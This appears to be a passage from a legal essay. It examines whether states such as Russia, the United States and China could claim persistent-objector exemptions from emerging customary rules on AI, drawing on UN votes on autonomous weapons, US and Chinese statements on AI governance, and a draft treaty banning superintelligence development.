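If the duty already covers AI, it is too late to object. The ICJ described the environmental duty as existing law in 1996, and the states that appeared before it in 2025 generally accepted that duty. A state that first objected over AI would be a subsequent objector. The United States would find it especially awkward to claim a history of opposition because it won *Trail Smelter*.

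A state also could not count on a new chance to object each time judges applied the duty to something new. If the ICJ had treated the climate duty as a new customary rule, a state could have exempted itself by objecting while the rule was forming, perhaps in the 1990s and 2000s. The Court instead treated the duty as an application of existing law, so there was no such period. A tribunal could do the same with AI years from now and hold that the duty had applied from the start.

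A holdout would therefore do better to argue that the duty does not cover AI. It could say that the cases concern the environment, that the feared harm is speculative, and that states have not accepted such a duty for AI. As a fallback, it could declare that it objects to any expansion of custom to cover AI. That objection could succeed only if the judges saw the duty's application to AI as a new rule rather than part of the old duty.

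Such a denial would also weaken the state's own claims against others. A country with a large AI industry probably has rivals with large AI industries, and if a rival's system caused a disaster on its territory, it would want to argue that the rival had owed it reasonable care. That would be hard after years of insisting that no such duty existed. The government might prefer to accept the duty and maintain that its own regulation satisfies it, in which case it would need laws and inspections that it could show to a sceptical court.

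## Autonomous weapons: the record of Russia and the United States

Russia already argues much this way about autonomous weapons, which identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. It accepts that existing law governs them but denies that a new rule is needed. The United States also opposes treaty talks, though it voted for the UN's resolutions on the subject until 2025. No other field of AI has so many governments seeking a binding rule and such clearly identified opponents. The two countries' statements and votes are therefore the best available evidence of how a state might object to an AI treaty and what its objection might omit.

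### The weapons convention and the proposed rule

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. A Group of Governmental Experts does the detailed work. The convention is a framework, and separate protocols prohibit or restrict particular weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. There are five protocols, and the newest, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

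The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others accept. Human Rights Watch (2024) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using this practice to block treaty negotiations. The organization helped found the campaign Stop Killer Robots, so it is not a neutral observer.

Most supporters of a treaty want a two-tier rule. The first tier would prohibit systems that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and systems that target people. The second would regulate all other autonomous weapons so that people keep meaningful control over how they are used. The UN Secretary-General has called for negotiations on this model.

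### The votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, asking the Secretary-General for a report. The Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, had debated the draft on 1 November, and UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) records what Russia and the United States said.

Russia voted against. Most of its explanation was about the forum. It wanted the discussion to stay with the expert group in Geneva, where "all the key States" developing the technology took part. It said that the group struck a reasonable balance between humanitarian concerns and countries' "legitimate defence interests", and should keep working by consensus. But Russia also took a position on the law, saying that international law fully applies to these weapons and does not need updating, and that it opposed "any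 international legally binding instrument" on them. It also opposed a moratorium on developing or using the weapons and "the technologies used to create them". It added that such weapons can make fewer errors than human operators.

The United States supported the draft. It said "the time is not right" to begin negotiating a binding instrument, and promoted draft articles it had submitted that March with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The articles were meant to clarify how the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. The American delegate said states had to do this work before they could responsibly negotiate a binding text.

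In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution arranging consultations in New York. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, the United States voted in favour, and China, India and Israel were among those abstaining (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024). Human Rights Watch reports that the resolution did not call for treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them. In its explanation, Russia repeated that the law needed no modernizing, but it replaced its earlier sentence about binding instruments with opposition to "any artificial prohibitions on the development and use of such systems" (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2024).

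The United States moved from support to opposition in 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists six votes against Resolution 80/57, from Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Burundi had voted for the 2024 text and Israel had abstained. India, which had also abstained in 2024, voted in favor. India (2025) thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns and repeated that the weapons convention was the right forum.

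The American reversal probably had more to do with the change of administration in Washington than with the wording of the 2025 text. The text called on the convention's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", which the United States may have disliked. But it also dropped the New York consultations and left the work to the expert group, which the United States had described that October as "the best forum" for it. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) criticised the text as too modest. In an explanation of vote on a separate resolution about military AI in general, the new administration rejected UN control of AI altogether.

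On 29 October 2026 the First Committee went further and called on the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold lists the five states that voted against as Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The table's 2026 totals are from this committee vote, which comes before the full Assembly's vote.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia | United States | Source of totals |
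|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Against | For | Human Rights Watch |
| Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Against | For | UN General Assembly |
| Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against | United Nations |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Against | Løvold |

### The expert report of September 2026

The expert group's mandate was to formulate the elements of an instrument by consensus in time for the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. It worked from a "rolling text" that the chair revised after each session. Forty-two states declared in September 2025 that the text was good enough to begin negotiations on.

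The group's last session ran from 31 August to 5 September 2026 and ended with an agreement. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the result as a text, agreed by 128 countries, that defines these weapons and is a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Campaigners were disappointed. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold writes that the group adopted a "heavily watered-down" report after the two countries had gradually weakened its wording. Both preferred voluntary guidelines to a protocol.

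By weakening a text instead of voting against it, an objector avoids being blamed for blocking it. If the objector joined a consensus on strong language about prohibitions, it would contradict its objection unless it entered a disclaimer. Russia and the United States weakened the report first, so they could accept it without endorsing a ban.

The agreed definition may still help the ban's supporters later. A customary rule can hardly form while states disagree about what it covers, and Iran abstained in 2023 partly because the draft resolution did not clearly define the weapons.

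### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In October 2026, seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee of the Review Conference, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. A clear majority backed his proposal when the conference met in Geneva on 16 November.

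Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day. In an interview for *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the dispute was about the European Union's speaking rights. He said the conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and worked informally all week.

Løvold describes how the draft mandate became weaker. By Thursday evening it included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". It also suggested that the result would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". On Friday afternoon the term "framework protocol" appeared, though nobody seemed sure what it meant. Treaty supporters then gave up the word "protocol" in stages. At about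 two on Saturday morning the draft called on states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three.

The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and will decide only at the end whether it will be binding. The legal news site Jurist reports that during the week Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* thought a protocol "at least"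 remained possible.

### Whether "existing law suffices" is an objection

No court or government appears to have asked whether Russia or the United States is a persistent objector on autonomous weapons. The only way to answer the question is to apply the International Law Commission's text and Green's criteria to what the two states have said.

Russia's main argument, that the law needs no updating, falls short of the clear refusal that the Commission requires, because a government can think a new rule unnecessary and still consider itself bound once the rule exists. In the Agent Orange litigation, the United States treated its repeated denials that a rule existed as objections, but in those denials it had stated that the law allowed the use of herbicides. Russia's argument leaves open which autonomous weapons existing law allows.

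Russia has insisted for years that existing law applies in full to autonomous weapons, and this argument could work against it. In its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion, the ICJ said that states must never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. Using an autonomous weapon that cannot do so is therefore already unlawful, and Russia, given its position, could not claim an exemption. Judges might also find that the older rules on distinguishing targets require some human control. If they treated this as an application of existing law, as the ICJ treated the climate duty in 2025, Russia would have no new rule to object to.

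The objectors have not disputed the starting point of that reasoning either. In 2025 the Assembly voted separately on a paragraph affirming that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). Reaching Critical Will gives the vote as 147 to none, with nine abstentions, in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*.

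Russia has tried to limit what others can derive from existing law. In 2023 and 2024 it denied that the principles of humanity, public conscience and human rights alone are enough to justify banning a type of weapon. If a court derived a general requirement of human control, it would most likely do so from these principles, so this denial may be more useful to Russia than its better-known statement about updating the law.

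### Russia against the five criteria

Russia's statements opposing a binding instrument and "any artificial prohibitions" come much closer to a real objection. They are public, and other governments heard them. "Any" prohibition could include a customary one, although Russia was explaining a vote on a resolution about future talks and probably had negotiated prohibitions in mind. The phrase about the technologies used to create the weapons matters for AI more widely because it covers research as well as finished weapons. Russia would still have to object separately to a ban on civilian AI systems.

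Russia's 2023 and 2024 explanations on autonomous weapons do not mention customary law. Russia evidently knows how to address the subject, since in 2018 it joined the other four recognized nuclear powers in denying that the treaty banning nuclear weapons contributed to custom.

Russia has a strong record on persistence. It voted against the 2023, 2024 and 2025 resolutions and the 2026 draft, explained its position at length, and held out at the Review Conference until the last night.

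The Review Conference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the decisive talks took place behind closed doors and outsiders know Russia's position mostly from journalists. The delegates in the room heard Russia's objections, but twenty years later Russia might have trouble proving exactly what it rejected. Its head of delegation reportedly told colleagues that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. That explains the refusal to negotiate, but it does not show what Russia thought the law was. A short written statement on the public record the next morning would have been better evidence than the whole night's bargaining.

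Russia has also been fairly consistent. It opposed any binding instrument in 2023. In November 2026 it agreed to help elaborate an instrument that might become binding, which a critic could call inconsistent, but it had removed the reference to prohibitions, and the words "by consensus" let it refuse the result. Agreeing to discuss a text did not commit Russia to accepting its contents. If the expert group produces a draft with prohibitions, Russia will have to repeat its objection then, because silence during the drafting would be easier to hold against it than the decision to take part.

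Timeliness is not a problem if the rule in question is new. We cannot yet know whether Russia would keep objecting after a rule had formed.

### The United States and the changed vote

A tribunal would find no objection to a rule in the American record up to 2024, and no statement that the United States would refuse to accept a prohibition. The United States said that the time was not right for negotiations and that other work had to come first. Both points are about timing, and the second implies that states might responsibly negotiate a binding instrument one day.

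The United States' votes in 2023 and 2024 did not necessarily destroy a later objection. The resolutions requested a report and arranged consultations, but did not declare any weapon unlawful. When the United States supported the first one, it said that it did not want a treaty yet. These votes resemble its 1970 vote for the common heritage principle, which did little damage to its later objection because no rule on seabed mining had formed. The recent votes are less awkward, since in 2023 the United States endorsed a procedure rather than a principle.

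The consistency requirement also applies only from a state's first objection, so a state may move from support to opposition while the law is still unsettled, though its record of objection will be shorter. Moving from opposition to support does more harm to a claim of exemption. If India ever sought exemption from a ban on autonomous weapons, it would have to explain its 2025 vote. It could do so only because that resolution did not contain a ban and because India had said on the record that military necessity must be balanced against humanitarian concerns.

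The harder problem for the United States is the content of its opposition since 2025. It voted against the resolutions of 2025 and 2026 and, according to Jurist, favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions at the Review Conference. Preferring voluntary norms does imply that a state does not want to be bound. But a vote without an explanation does not show what the state thinks of the customary rule, and hostility to the UN as a regulator is an objection to an institution. Custom can form without the UN if most states come to treat the first tier as law through their own military manuals, statutes and protests. An American complaint about UN control would not be an objection to that rule.

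On Green's strict standard, the United States has so far opposed a treaty but has hardly begun to object to a customary rule. It still has time to object, though a future administration could reverse the US position, as happened in 2025. A vote for a text declaring certain weapons unlawful would contradict an objection much more seriously than the votes of 2023 and 2024 do.

### Whether a customary rule is forming

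The votes make a customary rule look closer than it is. The 164 states that supported Resolution 80/57 supported further work. On the paragraph about completing an instrument with a view to negotiations, the vote was 138 to five, with 14 abstentions. The campaign's count of 98 is a better measure of support for binding rules, and it includes states that are merely open to negotiating them. (The campaign's own headline, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, leaves that qualification out.)

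A state that supports a treaty, even strongly, is not thereby claiming that the weapons are already illegal. Supporters argued at the Review Conference that the states that drafted the existing laws of war did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. That is a good reason to write a new rule, but supporters who give it concede that the rule does not exist yet. In 1996 the ICJ drew the same conclusion from resolutions that called for a convention against using nuclear weapons.

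Each side's legal argument helps the other. The states that want a ban say there is a gap in the law, which helps Russia and the United States deny that any customary ban exists. Russia and the United States say the law already covers these weapons, which helps anyone who wants to derive restrictions from it. Supporters of a ban could improve their case by arguing that the first tier mostly restates existing law, at least for weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, and that only the second tier is new.

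The American draft articles of 2023, which aimed to clarify how the laws of war apply, would fit that strategy fairly well. If states adopted such a text, even a voluntary one, a court could later cite it as evidence of what custom already required, and a country that had proposed it would find it hard to claim an exemption. A state that wants to avoid new obligations has reason to be careful with the word "codify", which stayed in the Geneva drafts until late in the week.

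State practice is the weakest part of the case for a customary ban. Human Rights Watch notes that some autonomous systems have existed for years within narrow limits, and that many of the states that opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained have invested heavily in military AI. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post mentions growing alarm over the use of lethal autonomous weapons in conflicts in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. However, human pilots steer many of the drones in those wars, and the use of those drones is not evidence about autonomous weapons. Still, nobody has shown a general practice of renouncing autonomous weapons out of a sense of legal duty, and states without them may be unable to build them.

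Both tiers of the proposed rule depend on "meaningful human control", which different armies may interpret differently. In *North Sea*, the ICJ doubted that a provision could become general law while states still disputed the meaning of "special circumstances". A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be easier to state as a rule, and would probably become custom sooner if states agreed on it.

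### Preventing a rule, and what happens if that fails

For now, neither country needs an exemption. Their conduct can be interpreted as an attempt to stop a rule from forming, much like that of the nuclear-armed states. If so, the gaps in their objections hardly matter. Their opposition is evidence that states do not generally accept a ban, and it carries extra weight because both are major military powers with a large stake in the technology and could claim to be specially affected. Russia's remark about "all the key States" comes close to this argument, although Russia used the phrase to defend a forum. China, another important developer, abstained in both 2024 and 2025.

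Russia and the United States have much less support for their position on autonomous weapons than the nuclear powers have for theirs on nuclear weapons. In December 2025, six states opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons, while 45 opposed the one on the treaty banning nuclear weapons on the same day. The texts differ, since the nuclear resolution urged states to join an existing ban, and the resolution on autonomous weapons would have lost many of its 164 votes if it had declared them illegal. But NATO collectively supports the nuclear powers' position, while most American allies voted with the majority on autonomous weapons. Belgium, which is covered by NATO's nuclear statements, was one of the seven states that led the campaign for a protocol.

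The consensus practice in Geneva also gives the objectors only limited protection, because it lets Russia block a protocol to the weapons convention but doesn't stop other states from acting elsewhere. Rauf told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to leave the convention if talks there remain blocked. He compared this to the Oslo Process, the separate negotiations that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. He thought their decision would depend on the results of 2027 and 2028 and on their political will.

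States have concluded weapons treaties without the main military powers. When the First Committee voted on the cluster munitions convention in November 2023, 139 states supported it, 35 abstained, including the United States, and only Russia voted against. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines received 161 votes in favor, with 16 abstentions. Russia again cast the only vote against, and the United States again abstained.

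Explanations given at that 2023 meeting show how easily governments outside such treaties neglect customary law. Cuba said that it could not give up anti-personnel mines while the United States remained hostile to it, India mentioned the defence of long borders, and Egypt complained that states had negotiated the mine treaty outside the UN. None of the three said whether it would accept the same ban as custom. If a treaty on autonomous weapons emerges from separate negotiations, Russia and the United States will presumably refuse to join it. If they give only reasons of this kind, their position on custom will remain as uncertain as it is now, although a customary rule will have become much more likely.

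## The United States record on international AI rules

The American votes on autonomous weapons are part of the country's broader opposition to international control of AI. Since February 2025 the United States has declined to sign a summit declaration on AI, voted against UN resolutions on military AI, and told the General Assembly that it "totally rejects" a global scheme to control AI. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) calls the administration and its allies lonely in insisting that development must accelerate without government rules. In 2024, however, the United States sponsored and signed AI texts itself. It has not mentioned customary law in its best-known refusals since then.

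That omission matters because governments can reject international AI rules in ways that have different legal effects. A government may decline to join an institution, such as a UN body that would supervise AI companies. It may oppose a policy, for instance by arguing that safety rules slow useful research. Or it may take a position on the law, by denying that a customary rule is forming or by declaring that it will not be bound if one forms. Only a position on the law counts as an objection under the International Law Commission's Conclusion 15. The United States, the United Kingdom and France took such a position in their 2017 joint statement on the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

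### What the United States accepted in 2024

On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, Resolution 78/265, without a vote. The United States led the drafting and gathered more than 120 co-sponsors. The resolution covers only non-military systems, and most of it is about spreading the benefits of AI to developing countries. But it also says that human rights must be respected throughout the life cycle of an AI system, including development, and it calls on states to stop using systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law.

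The resolution is not binding and does not prohibit building anything. A critic could still use the passage on human rights, because it applies existing law to the way companies develop AI. After sponsoring the resolution, the United States could hardly argue that international law has no bearing on AI development.

In September 2024 the United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization separate from the European Union, and the United States is not a member. According to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*, the convention requires its parties to apply principles such as transparency, privacy and oversight throughout an AI system's life cycle, assess harmful effects, and provide remedies when AI violates human rights. Each state decides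 how far these duties extend to private companies. The convention exempts national security work, on the understanding that such work is "consistent with applicable international law".

The convention enters into force three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. Signing did not make the United States a party, and the present administration's views make ratification unlikely. As with the 1994 seabed agreement, the United States must still not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. President Trump has attacked global control of AI in general terms, but without naming the convention. The duty is not very demanding here, because a state could develop almost any AI system without defeating the purpose of a treaty that exempts national security and leaves the treatment of companies largely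 to each government.

Later in 2024, the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The refusals of 2025

Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government complained that the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal properly with national security, which is nearly the opposite of Vance's complaint. A court could not infer either government's view of the law from its decision not to sign. The declaration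 also created no legal duties, so not signing it did not amount to rejecting a legal rule.

At a UN Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". This position clearly rejects control by international bodies, but a government could hold it and still accept that some kinds of AI development are unlawful. President Trump had been friendlier to international cooperation the day before. He told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

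The General Assembly's First Committee voted on two resolutions about military AI on 6 November 2025. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the more general one passed by 166 votes to five, with five abstentions. It urged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and arranged a three-day meeting in 2026 to exchange views. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. The American delegation had supported a similar text a year earlier, but now said the resolution risked creating a "global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under central control.

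This explanation is the best American statement of the year in form, because a delegation gave it on the record, about a particular text, to the governments voting on it. If those governments later claimed that the resolution had helped create a customary rule, the United States could show that it had opposed the resolution from the start and had described a global regime as something that did not yet exist. But the delegation objected to a regime with central control, which a customary rule does not have. It could have covered customary rules too by adding that the resolution neither reflected customary law nor contributed to it.

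The committee's other resolution dealt with AI in nuclear command and control systems. It passed by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions, and the United States again voted against. Klare writes that it called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans, not machines, have ultimate control over the use of these weapons. Biden and Xi had agreed to much the same principle a year before. The new administration might have rejected the principle, or it might only have objected to UN supervision. Evidence from November 2026 makes the second explanation more likely.

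### The Declaration on AI Opportunity

On 25 June 2026 the State Department presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Washington meeting of Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). This is a statement of policy, and a government can be legally bound by restrictions it considers unwise.

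Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau went further, saying it was necessary to dispel "the myth of AI global governance" developing in the UN and in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a body that China has promoted. This American statement comes closest to denying that international rules are forming. If no global governance is developing in these organizations, their resolutions and declarations are not evidence of an emerging custom. But Landau spoke only about governance by these two organizations and did not discuss rules that might grow out of national laws, protests or a treaty among other states.

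The number of countries behind the declaration may matter more than its wording. Landau said that more than 20 countries backed the initiative. Twenty dissenting states can do much more than one to stop a customary rule from forming, as the nuclear-armed states and their allies have found. But a government can support light regulation and still accept a ban on the most dangerous systems. To oppose a customary ban through this group, as NATO has done in its statements on nuclear weapons, the United States would have to persuade these countries to take a joint position on customary law.

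### "A globalist scheme"

Pressure for international AI rules had grown by September 2026. In the days before the General Assembly's annual debate, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China signed the call, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Several leaders of the American AI industry had asked for a coordinated slowdown, and a UN scientific report warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

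In his address to the Assembly on 22 September, Trump rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as quoted in Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026). He compared people who warn about AI to those who had warned about climate change. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) adds that he promised not to "stifle growth" and said his government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice.

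The speech easily meets some of the Commission's requirements. It was public, every government could hear it, and it came from a head of state, whose considered statements carry the most weight. It also came early, since no customary ban on AI development exists and none is clearly forming.

American lawyers could argue that the content is also sufficient. The Commission requires no particular wording, and a president who rejects "any attempt" at international control has presumably rejected control by customary law too. In the Agent Orange litigation, the United States treated its public denials of a rule as objections to it, although it had not written them with the Commission's criteria in mind.

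The argument is a respectable one, but I would expect a careful tribunal to reject it.

The denials about herbicides were statements about what the law allowed, whereas Trump said what the United States would not let others build. His words "scheme" and "constructs" suggest an agency or a treaty. He also named no specific rule. The United States may well want some international limits on AI, such as a ban on using it to design biological weapons, so rejecting control in general leaves other governments unsure which rules it would refuse. The speech is better evidence that the United States did not accept any emerging rule in 2026. That would help it argue that no custom had formed, but would not by itself exempt it from one.

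Trump also announced that his government would call AI "super intelligence" from then on. Most researchers reserve that term for systems far more capable than people. A later American statement about rules on "super intelligence" could therefore refer to every chatbot or only to systems that do not yet exist, which is too ambiguous for an objection under the persistent objector rule.

### Dealing with China

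The administration was negotiating with China while it rejected global rules. Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026. *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, July 2026) described the planned talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue under the Trump administration.

Xi visited Washington in the same week as Trump's UN speech. Afterwards the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but calls the subject "AI". The US Trade Representative,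 Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*), and Trump said he would leave regulation "exactly where it is".

A week later Trump seemed to step back. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that he had dismissed such calls and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies. Because the accord is voluntary, it has little bearing on customary international law.

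Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more positive on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes remarks in which he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" and said the leaders had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

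None of this amounts to a treaty limiting AI development. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. The United States also tightened restrictions on AI chip exports to China around the time of the summit. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the new curbs to test the improved relationship. The two leaders plan to meet next at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

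In 2025 the Trump administration voted against a UN resolution that asked nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. A year later, according to Bessent, Trump accepted human involvement in all military decisions that use AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the day he met Xi, Trump also told the Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that might constrain AI. The simplest explanation is that the administration objects more to the UN and to rules made by all countries together than to limits as such. If so, its hostility to "global governance" does not reliably indicate which legal rules it would refuse.

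### What others could quote against the United States

How damaging this record is depends on what the United States claims to have objected to. If its lawyers argued that Trump's speech was an objection to every international rule on AI, other governments could cite the resolution the United States sponsored in March 2024, its signature of the Council of Europe convention and its 2024 vote on military AI. They could also cite the Shenzhen agreement, which came only two months after the speech.

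If the United States instead objected only to a customary ban on developing a certain type of system, it could maintain that objection without contradicting its own record. The 2024 texts would hardly matter, because none of them prohibits development and all of them came before any such ban was forming. The incident channel would not matter either, since a state can exchange warnings about dangerous work and still insist that the work is lawful. A narrow objection would also be clearer than the sweeping rejections of 2025 and 2026.

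Bessent's remarks could still undermine a US objection. If the emerging rule prohibited systems that nobody can control, its supporters would quote his phrase about keeping human judgment in command and ask how the United States could object. US lawyers could reply that he was describing a policy aim in a speech about relations with one country. That reply would be weaker if Washington repeated the phrase in UN texts or in agreements with many countries.

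The talks with China could also affect the customary duty of care. If the two leading developers agreed on tests that every advanced model should pass before release, judges might use those tests to decide what reasonable care requires. An objection to a ban would not help an American company that had skipped the tests.

### China's support for UN oversight

China presents itself as supporting international rules on AI while the United States refuses to. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 endorsed discussions within the UN about creating an international body to govern AI. In July 2024 it sponsored a resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. China signed the Paris declaration and was not among the five states that voted against the general resolution on military AI in November 2025. Mills reports that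 Xi said in Washington in September 2026 that AI should remain "under human control". The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese government then called its dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

China has been more cautious when a text might restrict what it can build. It abstained in votes on autonomous weapons in 2024 and 2025. At a conference in Seoul in September 2024, it declined to endorse a non-binding "blueprint for action" on military AI that about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed. It also did not join the 2026 call for binding safety measures. Like the American absence in Paris, this proves little by itself, but the pattern suggests that China supports UN discussion more readily than binding limits.

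China is also building AI arrangements outside the UN. Asia Times (2026) reports that it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. These partnerships are compatible with UN oversight and may give China influence over what the UN eventually decides, but they do not show that China would accept a limit on its own laboratories.

China has therefore endorsed the institution that the United States rejects, and neither government has said whether it would accept a customary rule against developing certain systems. If such a rule began to form, China might find it harder to object, because other states would quote its years of support for UN governance and Xi's words about human control. Chinese lawyers could soundly answer that supporting a forum does not mean accepting every rule it produces. But they would still need a statement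 made while the rule was forming, because letters written for the lawsuit, like those in the *Congo* case, would not be enough.

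## A treaty halting superintelligence development, worked through for a state that refuses

No treaty bans building superintelligence, so neither the United States nor China has had to take a legal position on such a ban. Researchers have drafted treaties that would impose one, in enough detail to show which rules a refusing state would face. One draft accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction.

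### What the draft prohibits

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, has fifteen articles. Article I forbids members to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, or to let anyone in their jurisdiction do so. Article II defines it as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody knows how much further progress would produce such a system, so members must also forbid activities that "materially advance" towards it.

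Article IV sets its limits in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model. Members must ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. They must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which may monitor or pause them.

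Members must also move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities that the agency monitors continuously. The limit is low because adding chips shortens the time needed to perform 10²⁴ operations. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about four years, but 20,000 would need little more than a day.

If the agency receives credible information about hidden work, a majority of its 15-member Executive Council can approve a challenge inspection, and the country concerned must open the site within 24 hours. Other articles require monitoring of chip factories and restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips.

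Under the draft, only members may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, and requests to sell AI chips to non-members face a "presumption of denial". Article XII allows members to take "Protective Actions" as a last resort against any country, member or not, that is trying to build superintelligence "in violation of" Article I and several others. These actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and destroying AI hardware by military means.

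But a state outside the treaty cannot violate its articles, so Article XII makes legal sense against such a state only if the ban has become customary law. The drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law", and the wording may be a mistake.

The withdrawal clause also gives a government with doubts about the treaty a reason not to join in the first place. A member may leave on twelve months' notice, but during those months it must hand control of its large chip clusters to the agency or disable them, which a state that never joined does not have to do.

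### Later versions and other proposals

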